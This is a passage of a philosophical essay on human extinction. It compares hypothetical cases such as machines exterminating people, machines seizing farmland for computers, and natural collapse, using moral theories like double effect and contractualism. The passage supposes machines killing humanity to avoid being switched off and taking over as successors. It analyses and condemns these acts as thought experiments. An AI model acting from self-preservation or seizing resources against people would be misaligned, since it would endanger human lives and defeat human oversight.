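| Collapse with survivors | 7.2 billion | 90% | 50 trillion |
| Machines kill 90% and stop | 7.2 billion | 90% | 50 trillion |
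| Collapse kills everyone | 8 billion | 0% | 500 trillion |

After the swap, the collapse is 10 times as bad. The gap follows the chance of recovery, whoever or whatever does the killing.

If a disaster kills D people, F people would otherwise have lived in the future, and r is the chance of recovery, then the expected loss is D + (1 − r) × F. When F is very large, the deaths hardly affect the total, and the loss from extermination, which allows no recovery, is about 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the loss from collapse. That ratio is 2 at a 50 per cent chance of recovery and 100 at 99 per cent. Replacing Sagan's 500 trillion with a much bigger number hardly changes the ratio, but a much smaller number lowers it. If only 80 billion more people would ever have lived, the ratio at a 90 per cent chance of recovery falls from 10 to 5.8.

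The example treats a failure to recover as the loss of the whole future, which is probably too harsh. Rodriguez's estimates suggest that 800 million survivors would be very unlikely to die out, so most of the 10 per cent chance of not recovering would have to be the chance that people live on without ever rebuilding. If that world had half the value of a recovered one, the loss from the collapse would be equivalent to 25 trillion lives, and the ratio would rise to 20. The example also ignores the delay before recovery, but this matters less. Even if nobody were born for three centuries, the loss would be 15 billion of Sagan's 500 trillion lives.

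An equivalence theorist stops at the ratio of 1.1, and could rank the collapse as worse if it involved enough extra suffering. Jonas would consider only whether any people remained. Benatar would consider recovery bad because it would bring an expected 450 trillion more people into existence, and he thinks existence would harm every one of them. On his view, the extermination could be the better outcome, although he would condemn anyone who carried it out.

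### A slow ending

A collapse could also end in extinction, over two centuries rather than five years. Part of the population decline might then come from falling births, which cut no one's life short. Suppose the extermination takes forty years of life from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in all. If 2 billion people die forty years early in the collapse and everyone else lives a normal span, the loss is 80 billion years, a quarter as much.

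An equivalence theorist has to weigh this saving against the suffering of everyone who lives through the decline. On Narveson's account of new lives, each extra generation can make a slow ending worse but not better, because miserable new lives count against the ending and good ones don't count in its favor.

Benatar describes two burdens on the last generation. Their hopes for anything beyond their own lives come to nothing, and the society around them breaks down, because there are no younger people to grow the crops, run the hospitals and bury the dead. In a slow collapse, this could last for decades. But probably only the people near the end would suffer the distress of knowing that they are the last, since those who live through the early famines may well expect humanity to recover. In an extermination, everyone might know that they are the last, but only for a few weeks.

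A gentler decline is possible in principle. In what Benatar calls phased extinction, people go on having some children, perhaps at three quarters of the replacement rate, so that there are always enough young adults to look after the old. Far fewer people would live through the end. But on his view, being born seriously harms every one of those children, and he isn't sure the total harm would be smaller. A collapse would mix the two kinds of extinction, since hunger would kill some people and the rest would have too few children to replace them.

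Handfield thinks the last generations could face a tragic conflict. Their attachments and unfinished projects would give them strong reasons to have children and keep humanity going. But if life became wretched enough, it would be better, from an impartial point of view, for those children not to exist. People in the last stages of a collapse could easily face this conflict, while the victims of a quick extermination would not.

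### Machines that outlive us

In the six cases, the machines stop soon after the last human death. If they kept running, they might have value of their own. They might even count as humanity's continuation under the wider definitions of "humanity", though some of these definitions would not include every machine. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, include non-biological descendants only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

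The definition wouldn't matter to an equivalence theorist, because 8 billion people would be dead either way. A further-loss theorist would care how much of the lost value the machines could carry on. Someone who measures value by the number of happy lives has no obvious reason to care whether they run on cells or chips. Mogensen imagines a distant future with no human bodies but billions of minds that began as scans of human brains, each with a psychology much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Machines might also continue the sciences, and if they could act on moral reasons, there would still be moral agents of the kind that mattered to Jonas.

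One objection is that the machines might not be conscious, in which case most philosophers would say nothing matters to them and their survival does them no good. Mogensen worries about how the successors replace us. We might accept descendants very unlike us if they had changed for good reasons, through steps we could approve of. Machines that exterminated us would fail that test, and Mogensen sees little reason to trust the values of a successor that rises at our expense. People who want to preserve existing things of value would also object, because a universe full of contented machines might contain no human friendships or songs.

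We can add successors to the worked example by letting s be the share of the future's value that the machines carry. The extermination then causes 8 billion deaths and the loss of (1 − s) × 500 trillion future lives. The collapse still causes the loss of 50 trillion future lives, assuming it leaves no successors of its own.

| Share carried by the machines | Future value lost in the extermination | Compared with the collapse |
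|---|---|---|
| None | 500 trillion lives | 10 times as bad |
| 20% | 400 trillion | 8 times |
| 50% | 250 trillion | 5 times |
| 90% | 50 trillion | About equal |

The two endings are about equally bad when the share of the future's value that the machines would carry equals the chance that humanity would recover from the collapse. If the machines carried all of the value, only the 8 billion deaths would count against the extermination, and the collapse would be more than 6,000 times as bad. Few people would accept that, and anyone who doesn't must either doubt that the machines could carry so much of the value or stop measuring the loss by adding up lives. Someone who is unsure of the share can use an average. If there is a one-in-five chance that the machines' future would be worth as much as ours, and it would otherwise be worth nothing, that counts as a share of 20 per cent.

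The share could also be negative. Mogensen notes that digital minds might be easy to copy and very unlike any minds we know, so they could make the future extremely good or extremely bad. If the machines' lives were as bad as ours would have been good, the extermination would be 20 times as bad as the collapse. Benatar's argument applies to every being that can feel, so he would expect a negative share from any conscious machines and would prefer machines that stopped running.

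## Judging the act: aiming at death, foreseeing it and letting it happen

The six cases are equally bad as outcomes, but the conduct in them may not be equally wrong. In case 6 a volcano causes the deaths, so no one acts wrongly. In the other five cases people or machines cause the deaths, and many philosophers think it matters whether they aim at those deaths, only foresee them or let them happen. We can judge machines and people by the same standards if we assume for now that the machines are moral agents, although philosophers dispute whether any real machine could be one.

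### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if the defender intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

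The standard modern example compares two pilots. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will also kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. Many people think the tactical bomber may be justified and the terror bomber is not.

In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

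1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a serious enough reason for permitting the bad effect.

Michael Walzer adds that the agent must try to keep the harm small, even at some cost or risk to himself.

Case 1 fails the second condition because the machines destroy the harvests to get rid of people. If they want people gone as a means to something else, such as their own safety, the case also fails the third condition.

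In case 2, the machines want the farmland for computers, and they would get their computers even if nobody starved, so they pass the second and third conditions. But they fail the fourth, because extra computing power does not justify letting 8 billion people die. They also fail Walzer's condition if they could have built the computers in the desert.

Case 4 is harder to judge. Growing food is good, and the people who overuse the soil don't aim at a famine or gain anything from one. They might have a serious enough reason to run the risk if they had no other way to feed themselves, but not if much of the water goes on lawns and golf courses. It also matters that they risk a collapse without making it certain.

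So the machines in case 2 act wrongly by the standards of double effect, even though they intend nobody's death. The doctrine doesn't permit a harm just because the agent foresees it without intending it, and the encyclopedia lists the belief that it does as a common mistake. For example, a doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he only meant to stop the pain.

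Intention could make a difference if the machines had a very good reason to act, such as needing the Earth's farmland to save 80 billion people on another planet. On the traditional Catholic version of the doctrine, they might be allowed to take the land, but not to kill innocent people as a means to the rescue, however many it saved. On a less absolute version, killing as a means only needs a stronger justification. The doctrine doesn't set thresholds, but someone might hold, for example, that saving 16 billion people would justify taking the land, while only saving 80 billion would justify killing everyone on it.

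Aquinas's argument for self-defense would justify almost none of the killing, even if the machines feared that people would switch them off. He allowed only as much force as the defense requires, and almost none of the people killed would have been able to switch the machines off.

### Using people and removing them

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguished the two bombers in a different way. He argued that an act is especially hard to justify when the agent deliberately involves the victims in a plan, in order to get something out of their involvement, and this harms them. He called this direct agency. The agent doesn't have to want the harm itself.

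Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds. In one, the agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, since bombing an empty city would frighten nobody. In the other, the victims are an obstacle the agent wants to remove. Quinn thought it would be natural to find using people harder to justify than removing them. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the victims had never been there. An agent who uses people would have lost something, while an agent who removes them would have been spared some trouble.

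Stories about machines differ in whether the machines use people or remove them as obstacles. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI intent, the machines use people by turning human bodies into building material. Machines that killed everyone to prevent their own shutdown would be removing an obstacle, which on Quinn's view is less hard to justify than using people, even though this is the ending people most often worry about. In case 2, the machines do neither, at least while they occupy only empty fields. If the farmers refuse to leave and the machines drive them off to starve, the machines are removing an obstacle.

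Quinn's reason for judging direct agency more severely was broadly Kantian. He thought that when people would have to lose their lives, bodily integrity or freedom to serve someone's goal, they should serve it only by choice. An agent who involves them without their consent treats them as though they existed for his purposes.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that indirect harm can be just as disrespectful as direct harm. They imagine a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In one version, we ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to fetch the box it is in, and it kills her once she has carried it clear of the books. In another, we carry the box to the far end of the room ourselves, put it on the table where Mary is working and run. Quinn should find our conduct easier to justify in the second version, because we don't use Mary to save the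 books and she just happens to be sitting where we put the bomb. Fischer and his co-authors see no difference, and they think the pointlessness of her death in the second version is part of what makes our conduct so objectionable.

The machines in case 2 resemble the people who leave the bomb on Mary's table in that they don't need anyone to die to achieve their aims. A starving farmer might reasonably feel that this makes the machines' conduct no better.

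### The problem of closeness

Machines that take everything we need to live might claim that they never intended our deaths. Philosophers call this kind of worry the problem of closeness, and the best-known example comes from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite as flood water rises. If they blow him up, they might say that they intended only to blast him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this was ridiculous, but admitted that it is hard to say how close a harm has to be to what someone aims at before it counts as part of the aim.

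Jonathan Bennett showed that the problem affects the bombers too. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the war is over, so his plan would work just as well if they all came back to life afterwards. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man agrees to break into a zoo and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper, and argues at his trial that he only meant to kill a mammal. Someone could make the same excuse for a machine that killed people while following orders to clear all large mammals from a stretch of farmland.

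Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide what counts as too close:

- FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, separates harms that an intended act constitutes from harms that it merely causes. Blowing a man to pieces is a way of killing him, so nobody can intend the explosion and disown the death.
- Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that some effects are so tightly bound to the chosen means that a rational person can't intend one without the other. Delaney admits that nobody has turned this into a precise test.
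- Quinn's definition of direct agency avoids the question, because it is enough that the terror bomber means to drop bombs on the civilians.

On FitzPatrick's test, machines that broke down human bodies for their carbon would intend to kill. Machines that took the farmland probably would not, because losing a field causes death only through months of hunger. But the machines in case 2 need people to stop using the land and water. If they take all of it, they must intend that people have none, and some readers will find that too close to intending their deaths. Delaney's looser test allows for that view.

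Stretching the test creates a problem in cases of self-defense. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) describes a defender who can stop a murderous attacker only by using a flamethrower at close range. McMahan finds it plausible that the defender intends only to disable the attacker, as Aquinas would have said. But if the terror bomber intends to kill because killing people is so close to making them look dead, then the defender seems to intend to kill as well.

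Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, defends double effect against the objection, while *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the objection's strongest version remains unsolved. The answer makes little practical difference for the machines in case 2 as it stands, because even if they are right that they never intended our deaths, they had no good enough reason to cause them.

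### Doing harm and allowing it

On one view, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A mountain rescuer, for example, may drive past a trapped man but may not push a boulder onto him. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* points out that people who hold this view can still permit killing one person to save billions, because the benefit is so much larger than the harm.

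The distinction between doing and allowing harm is independent of the distinction between aiming at harm and foreseeing it. Machines could therefore end humanity in four ways: they could kill people or let them die, and in either case they could aim at the deaths or merely foresee them.

| | The machines aim at the deaths | The machines only foresee the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **They do the harm** | They destroy the crops to be rid of people (case 1). | They take the farmland to build computers (case 2). |
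| **They allow the harm** | They could cure a crop disease but hold back because they want people gone. | They could cure the disease but are busy with other work. |

Burning coal does harm, since the gases it releases heat the planet and the heat damages crops. A government that could restrict the burning and doesn't is allowing harm, unless it also owns the power stations or pays for the coal. The phrase "failing to cut emissions" can blur this difference. A company that fails to cut its emissions is still emitting, just as a driver who fails to brake still runs the pedestrian over. (How to judge emitters who each make a tiny difference is a further problem.)

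Withdrawing food or power can be either doing harm or allowing it, depending on who supplied it. If machines have been growing food on their own land and giving it away, and then stop, they allow people to starve. If they shut down a power station that people built for themselves, they do harm, like an intruder who switches off a hospital patient's ventilator. The distinction is less clear when people have come to depend on the supplier. A man who persuades a non-swimmer to ride on his back to the middle of a lake can't stop carrying him and claim that he merely let the other man drown. Machines that had taken over all the farming and then stopped would be in much the same position, particularly if they had encouraged people to give up their own farms.

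The main agents in cases 1, 2 and 4 all do harm, so the distinction doesn't separate those cases. Within case 4, it separates the people who wear out the soil from those who could have stopped them. Quinn grounds the distinction in rights, which helps explain why it might matter here. People have a stronger claim not to have their land taken than to be helped to keep it fertile.

### The paralysis argument

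*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should try to do as little as possible for the rest of their life. *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) explains the argument using the example of a drive to the cinema. The drive slightly changes the traffic, so other people get home a little earlier or later. Some of them then conceive different children than they otherwise would have, and those children affect the traffic in turn. Over the centuries, the drive leads to some fatal accidents and prevents others.

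Suppose the drive eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents another 100. If harms and benefits count equally, they cancel out. But if harm we do counts twice as much as harm we allow, and good we do gets no extra weight, the drive scores 100 − (2 × 100) = −100. Staying perfectly still scores zero, because we only allow whatever happens then. The same calculation counts against almost everything anyone does.

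If everybody constantly causes deaths somewhere, the people who overuse the soil in case 4 may be no different from anyone else. It is then hard to single out farmers or coal companies for causing some of those deaths.

MacAskill and Mogensen suggest avoiding paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future, so that the good a person does outweighs even the double-counted harm. In the example, a life spent this way might prevent 300 deaths for every 100 it caused, giving a positive score of 300 − 200 = 100. On the further-loss view, reducing the risk of extinction would be an obvious way to achieve a positive score.

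Other replies try to keep ordinary life permissible without so demanding a duty. One is that staying still also changes the traffic, so it doesn't take anyone out of the causal chain. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, MacAskill and Mogensen concede that some other strategy might avoid doing harm better than paralysis does, but they suspect it would be about as unattractive. Another is that later drivers make their own choices, so a driver who runs a red light in 2150 is the one who kills the pedestrian. But this would also excuse much of what we ordinarily count as causing harm, such as selling a gun to a man who has said whom he plans to shoot.

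A more promising reply is based on what each person could object to beforehand. The drive is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so nobody has a reason to object to it in advance. Burning coal and exhausting the soil, however, predictably make harvests worse, so people who depend on those harvests can object in advance. But if wrongness depends on what agents can predict, people could avoid wrongdoing by refusing to find out what their actions will do. The people in case 5, who don't know the risk, should therefore have to show that they had no good reason to look into it.

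### Does intention make an act wrong?

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. If a pilot asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, we would want to know how important the factory is and how many children would die. It would be very odd to tell him that it all depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs, because he is asking about the act and can't find the answer by examining his own mind.

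Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, makes a related point with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a sixth. The surgeon leaves the sixth patient alone, but only because a senior colleague is watching and he wants a promotion. He does the right thing even though his reason is terrible.

In *Moral Dimensions*, T. M. Scanlon explains why intention seems to matter so much if it doesn't make acts wrong. He separates whether an act is permissible from what it means, which depends on the agent's reasons and what they show about the agent's attitude to other people. A woman who brings soup to a sick neighbor because she hopes to inherit his house does nothing impermissible, but he would have good reason to think differently of her if he found out. On this account, the terror bomber acts wrongly because killing civilians to frighten a government is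 not among the acceptable exceptions to the rule against killing, though we also learn something about him from his state of mind.

On this view, cases 1 and 2 are both wrong because the machines had no justification for causing 8 billion deaths. The machines are hostile to us in case 1 and indifferent to us in case 2, which affects what their acts mean but doesn't make either act more impermissible than the other.

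McMahan offers a pair of cases against this view. A man asks his rich uncle to run out into the rain and close the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. In one version the nephew ignored the risk as too small to matter, and in the other he sent his uncle out because he hoped to inherit. McMahan thinks this difference in intention completely changes the morality of what the nephew did, although the request and the risk were the same. Someone who agrees with Scanlon could answer that the request was permissible both times, and that the second version shows that the nephew is a horrible person.

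A version about extinction has to use a smaller risk, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose two groups of machines run the same useful experiment, which has a one-in-ten-billion chance of destroying every harvest on Earth. The first group runs it for the results, and the second in the hope of a disaster. Anyone who thinks only the second group acts wrongly believes that intention can make an act wrong.

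### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists reach a conclusion like Thomson's for a different reason. If an act's rightness depends on its outcome, the machines in cases 1 and 2 act equally wrongly, since they are certain to cause the same deaths. The distinction between doing and allowing also doesn't matter in itself, so someone who could easily have stopped the machines and chose not to may have acted just as wrongly.

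Intention can still be useful evidence of how dangerous machines are. In an ordinary disaster, machines that want us gone are more dangerous than machines that only want farmland, because they will try again if the first attempt leaves survivors, while the others will stop once they have the land. The six cases remove this difference by stipulating that everyone dies.

For case 4, a consequentialist compares the risk of extinction with the harm done by avoiding it. Suppose that using less soil and water would itself cause 50 million deaths from hunger. If we count only deaths, it is wrong to carry on once the chance of extinction exceeds 50 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.6 per cent. If we also count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, it is wrong at any chance above about one in 10 million. In case 5, consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results must say that the people acted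 wrongly without knowing it, while those who judge by expected results can say that they did nothing wrong.

### What people could object to

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. She considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause suffering and early death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count, because only people who exist at some time can reasonably reject a principle. The loss of civilization can matter indirectly, if it distresses someone.

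How extinction comes about then makes a large difference:

- **Forced extinction.** Everyone whom the machines kill has a very strong objection, and the machines' wish for more computers can't outweigh it. Nor could a noble cause easily do so. Finneron-Burns discusses Crake, a character in a Margaret Atwood novel who sets out to exterminate humanity for the sake of the environment. Even if this were central to his own life, she thinks a person's reason not to be killed must outweigh it. Forced sterilization would kill nobody, but people could still object to losing control of their bodies and the chance to have children.
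- **Risked extinction.** In case 4, people who might die can object to the overuse of soil and water, and people who would go hungry without it can object to stopping. Contractualists compare individual complaints and don't add them up, so 8 billion people at risk do not make each complaint any stronger. They disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of death should count as a small complaint or as the full complaint of whoever ends up dying.
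- **Chosen extinction.** If everybody freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, no one would have grounds to object.

Finneron-Burns treats causing extinction and allowing it alike, because she doesn't think the distinction matters much here.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to how Finneron-Burns dismisses the people who would never be born. They argue that contractualism doesn't by itself rule out claims from possible people, and that such claims might be real but weaker than ours. If so, even a chosen extinction could wrong someone. Finneron-Burns rejects the stronger claim that we wrong every possible person we fail to create. She argues that every combination of a sperm and an egg is a possible person, so if the claim were true, we would all be acting wrongly all the time.

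### Contempt and carelessness

Kant held that people matter in their own right and that we must never treat them merely as a means. Machines that broke us down for building material would literally violate this. In case 1, the machines treat human lives as something to get rid of. In case 2, they don't treat people as a means, but they still ignore everything that gives people a claim to live. Kagan remarked about double effect in general that the offensive attitude can be present whether harm is intended or only foreseen.

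Intending to kill also doesn't require hatred. Delaney points out that someone can directly intend a harm without wanting it in any ordinary sense, so the machines in case 1 might regret having to kill us. Their regret would make little difference to a Kantian. A virtue ethicist might see some difference between a reluctant killer and a gleeful one, but would probably still call both unjust.

The machines in case 2 are callous, and opinions differ about whether that is a lesser vice than hostility, since an enemy at least notices us. Greed and recklessness are the obvious charges in case 4, but they don't fit everybody. A farmer who exhausts her last field to feed her children this winter is taking a terrible risk out of love. The people in case 5 may be completely innocent, or they may have been careless and never asked why their wells were drying up.

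### What a pro-extinctionist may do

Knutsson (2022) defends only moderate acts by people who think extinction would be less bad than humanity carrying on, and leaves killing everyone, forced sterilization and sabotage outside the argument. Someone with this view could, for example, argue that governments should spend less on colonizing space and more on preventing violence, or support a biotechnology that would relieve a great deal of illness but carried some risk of extinction.

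Knutsson reasons that people with other views regularly publish articles, advise governments and weigh the risks of new technology. If this is permissible for them, it should be permissible for someone who gives less weight to extinction, unless there is a special reason against it. One suggested reason is that such a person has bad aims. Knutsson replies that they don't have to aim at extinction, since their goal can be a future with less suffering.

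This reply is strongest for someone who would be relieved if the risky biotechnology turned out to be safe. A supporter who hoped for the accident would be more like the nephew who sends his uncle out in the storm. McMahan would presumably condemn that supporter, while Thomson would ask only whether the benefits justified the risk.

### Verdicts on the cases

The table applies each approach to the cases as described, assuming the machines have no special justification. It leaves out case 6, where nobody acts. Most verdicts on case 3 depend on how much its participants foresee.

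| Approach | Case 1: machines want us gone | Case 2: machines take the farmland | Case 3: machine-run economy | Case 4: people run a known risk | Case 5: people don't know the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialism (expected results)** | Wrong | As wrong as case 1 | Wrong if the deaths are foreseeable | Wrong if the risk outweighs the cost of avoiding it | Not wrong, unless finding out was cheap and likely to help |
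| **Double effect** | Wrong, because the machines intend the deaths | Wrong, because they lack a serious enough reason | Wrong if participants foresee the deaths | Wrong if the need is not serious enough | No verdict, since nobody foresees the harm |
| **Doing and allowing** | Wrong, as harm done | Wrong, as harm done | Buyers of land do harm; regulators may only allow it | Users of the soil do harm; bystanders allow it | Harm done, perhaps with an excuse |
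| **Scanlon and Thomson on intention** | Wrong; the motive adds nothing to the wrongness | Wrong for the same reason as case 1 | Depends on the justification, not the motive | Depends on whether the benefits justify the risk | Depends on what people could have known |
| **Finneron-Burns's contractualism** | Wrong, because every victim can object | Wrong, because every victim can object | Wrong if people could reasonably reject the rules of the economy | Depends on how the complaints compare | Wrong only if people could reasonably demand more caution |
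| **Kantian ethics** | Wrong, as contempt for persons | Wrong, as disregard for persons | Wrong if participants ignore the people it starves | Wrong if people impose the risk without regard for others | Not wrong if the ignorance is honest |
| **Virtue ethics** | Unjust and perhaps cruel | Callous | Greedy or indifferent | Often reckless, sometimes desperate | Innocent or careless |

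## Whether a killing is a worse event than an equally deadly accident

The machines in cases 1 and 2 act wrongly, and the volcano in case 6 doesn't. That affects how we judge the machines, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to save lives. Suppose a coastguard pilot has enough fuel to reach only one of two sinking boats, each with ten people aboard. A saboteur drilled holes in the first boat to kill its passengers, and the second hit a rock. If a wrongful killing is a worse event than an equally deadly accident, the pilot has a reason to fly to the sabotaged boat. If it isn't, the sabotage gives her no reason to prefer either boat.

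The pilot has to be a bystander, because anyone who had helped to cause one of the sinkings would have a special duty to the people on that boat. A company that had built murderous machines would not be a bystander, and neither would a government that had paid farmers to exhaust the soil.

Extinction complicates the choice. If machines and a volcano threatened the same 8 billion people, stopping only the machines would leave everyone to die from the eruption. A bystander would face exactly the pilot's choice only if there were two inhabited planets. With one planet, the realistic choice is which of two risks to reduce.

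### What the victims lose

The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes Maria, who will die unless she gets to a hospital. In one version, she can get there only by leaving Wilfred injured at the roadside to die. In another, she can get there only by running him over. As with the mountain rescuer, many people would excuse her only in the first version. Yet Wilfred loses his life and everyone he loves in both, and the essay argues that he has no reason to care which way he dies. Spending money to ensure that any avalanche that crushed him was a natural one would not help him, and the money should go to his children instead.

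The essay mainly discusses doing and allowing harm, but the same question applies to murder and accident. Suppose Wilfred must move to one of two islands. He has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being murdered on the first and a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident on the second. If being murdered were twice as bad for him as dying by accident, he should choose the second island despite the higher risk of death, but few people would advise him to do so.

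Still, being wronged may itself be a loss. A woman whose husband deceives her for thirty years has a worse marriage than she thinks, even if she never finds out. Similarly, it may be worse to die because someone thought your life was worthless than to die in a rockfall. The essay considers a related idea, that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged even if it makes his death no worse for him, but objects that this can't explain why killing is worse than letting die, because he is wronged only if killing is already worse. This circularity is less of a problem in the pilot's case, because we already agree that the saboteur acts wrongly and are asking only whether the wrong should matter to other people. But the case of the two islands suggests that any extra loss to the victim is fairly small.

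### Rights as goals

Amartya Sen gave a different reason for counting wrongs in *Rights and Agency* (1982). He proposed a "goal rights system", which treats rights violations as bad features of an outcome, alongside unhappiness, and judges acts partly by how well they prevent such violations.

In Sen's example, a racist gang plans to beat up Ali, a London shopkeeper, in a secluded place. His friend Donna can find out where he has gone and warn him only by breaking into another man's room. If we added up happiness, the gang's enjoyment might outweigh Ali's pain. If we treated rights as strict limits on what anyone may do, Donna would have to respect the other man's privacy. Sen thought she should break in, because the beating would be a much worse violation than the break-in.

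The example supports preventing violations, but not necessarily giving them priority over accidents. If Ali were walking towards a crumbling cliff instead of a gang, Donna would seem to have just as good a reason to break in. Sen also wrote about a right not to be hungry. If people have that right, the volcano's victims also go without something they have a right to, and a goal rights system could rank cases 1 and 6 as equally bad. It would rank the extermination as worse only if it gave separate weight to the right not to be killed.

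Robert Nozick had already criticized the idea of minimizing violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", because it might justify punishing an innocent man to calm a murderous mob. That is a serious objection to violating one person's rights to protect other people's, but the pilot violates nobody's rights whichever boat she chooses.

### Whose reason is it?

Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if we can state it without mentioning the person who has it. Everyone has an agent-neutral reason to want fewer children to drown. A father's reason to save his own daughter is agent-relative, because it depends on her being his. *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) defines agent-neutrality in terms of which consequences a person should prefer. The preference is agent-neutral if it depends only on descriptions that don't refer to that person.

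Thomas Nagel thought that the duty not to kill is agent-relative. It gives each of us a reason not to kill anyone, rather than a reason to minimize the number of killings. This would explain why we may not murder one person to prevent five other murders. It would also mean that the duty binds the saboteur but not the pilot, who will kill nobody whichever way she flies.

Samuel Scheffler found it puzzling that, if killing is so objectionable, we should be forbidden to commit one killing that would prevent five more. Frances Kamm answers that the restriction reflects the victim's status. On her view, people are inviolable, meaning that nobody may kill them even to save a larger number, and a murderer ignores this status without taking it away. It seems to follow that the pilot can't protect anyone's status by choosing to rescue the sabotaged boat, because its passengers keep that status even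 if they drown.

Kieran Setiya disputes the usual view that these restrictions are agent-relative. He argues that if you shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, you generally shouldn't want anyone else to do it either. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) finds this convincing as an account of common sense, and *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) also rejects the idea that bystanders should hope for the wrongful killing. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021), Cox and Hammerton reply that Setiya's theory misses some features of the restrictions it is meant to explain.

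Even if Setiya is right, a murder need not be worse than an accident. He seems to think that an ordinary killing is about as bad as an accidental death, while killing someone as a means to preventing greater harm is much worse. His view would oddly imply that if machines killed everyone on Earth to save a larger population elsewhere, that would be a worse event than if they had killed the same people for no good reason.

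Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, asks whether we must stop wrongful acts that would have the best results. Suppose a stranger is about to push a hiker in front of a runaway trolley to save five people on the track. Mogensen cites a large web survey in which only 11 per cent of people thought a push like this was permissible. But there is a plausible argument that we may let the stranger do it. To reject this argument, we would have to say that every wrong act gives other people a reason to prevent it, on top of their reason to protect the victim. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to value preventing wrongs in this way. If that is right, the pilot has no extra reason to fly to the sabotaged boat.

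*Preventing optimific wrongings* (2016) replies that it usually isn't wrong to let someone commit a wrong that leads to a better result, but that in some important cases the better result doesn't justify standing by. This doesn't help the pilot much, because she saves ten people either way.

### Stopping a wrong before it starts

In *Refuge and Aid* (2022), Victor Tadros takes up the bystander's question while discussing whether rich countries should give refugees priority over equally needy people elsewhere. He compares three groups. The first faces a natural threat. The second faces a threat from a wrong that someone has already committed. The third will face a threat only if certain people form wrongful motives, and we could persuade them not to.

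Tadros thinks we have little reason to save victims of a past wrong before victims of nature. It would seem wrong to choose between patients with a life-threatening illness by asking whose illness came from injustice. Saving the victims of the wrong also only changes who suffers from it. If the pilot flies to the sabotaged boat, the people on the rocks drown because the only helicopter is responding to the saboteur's crime.

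Talking the saboteur out of his plan is different because it prevents the crime. Tadros argues that potential victims have an interest in living among people who recognize that they matter, and that potential wrongdoers have a strong interest in not becoming wrongdoers. On this view, the case for prioritizing wrongs over accidents is weaker for bunkers and food stores, which only protect people from hostile machines, than for work that keeps machines from becoming hostile.

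Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, are more willing to put victims of injustice first. They reject the arguments that these victims suffer more and that helping them prevents future injustice or benefits the perpetrators. But they think corrective justice, the righting of wrongs, is valuable in itself and gives us a reason to put these victims first. The strength of this reason can depend on a person's connection to the wrong, and a large enough difference in harm can outweigh it.

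### Putting a weight on wrongful deaths

Let w be how bad a wrongful death is compared with an accidental one. If w is 1, they are equally bad, and if w is 2, one wrongful death is as bad as two accidental deaths.

Suppose one project would cut the chance of extermination by 1 percentage point, and another would cut the chance of an equally deadly natural disaster by 1.5 points. With 8 billion people at risk, and ignoring the small chance that both disasters would strike, the first project prevents 80 million expected deaths and the second prevents 120 million. If each death by extermination counts w times as much as a death in the natural disaster, the first project is better only if w is more than 1.5.

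Readers can estimate their own w by imagining more people on the boat on the rocks. Someone who would save eleven people there rather than ten on the sabotaged boat has a w below 1.1. Anyone who prefers the first project would have to choose the sabotaged boat even with fifteen people on the rocks. That choice is hard to defend if the wrong is only a tie-breaker. Tadros's argument could support a higher w for projects that stop machines from forming a murderous aim, although Tadros doesn't give a number. Kagan's warning also applies, since a weight that seems right for ten deaths may not be right for 8 billion.

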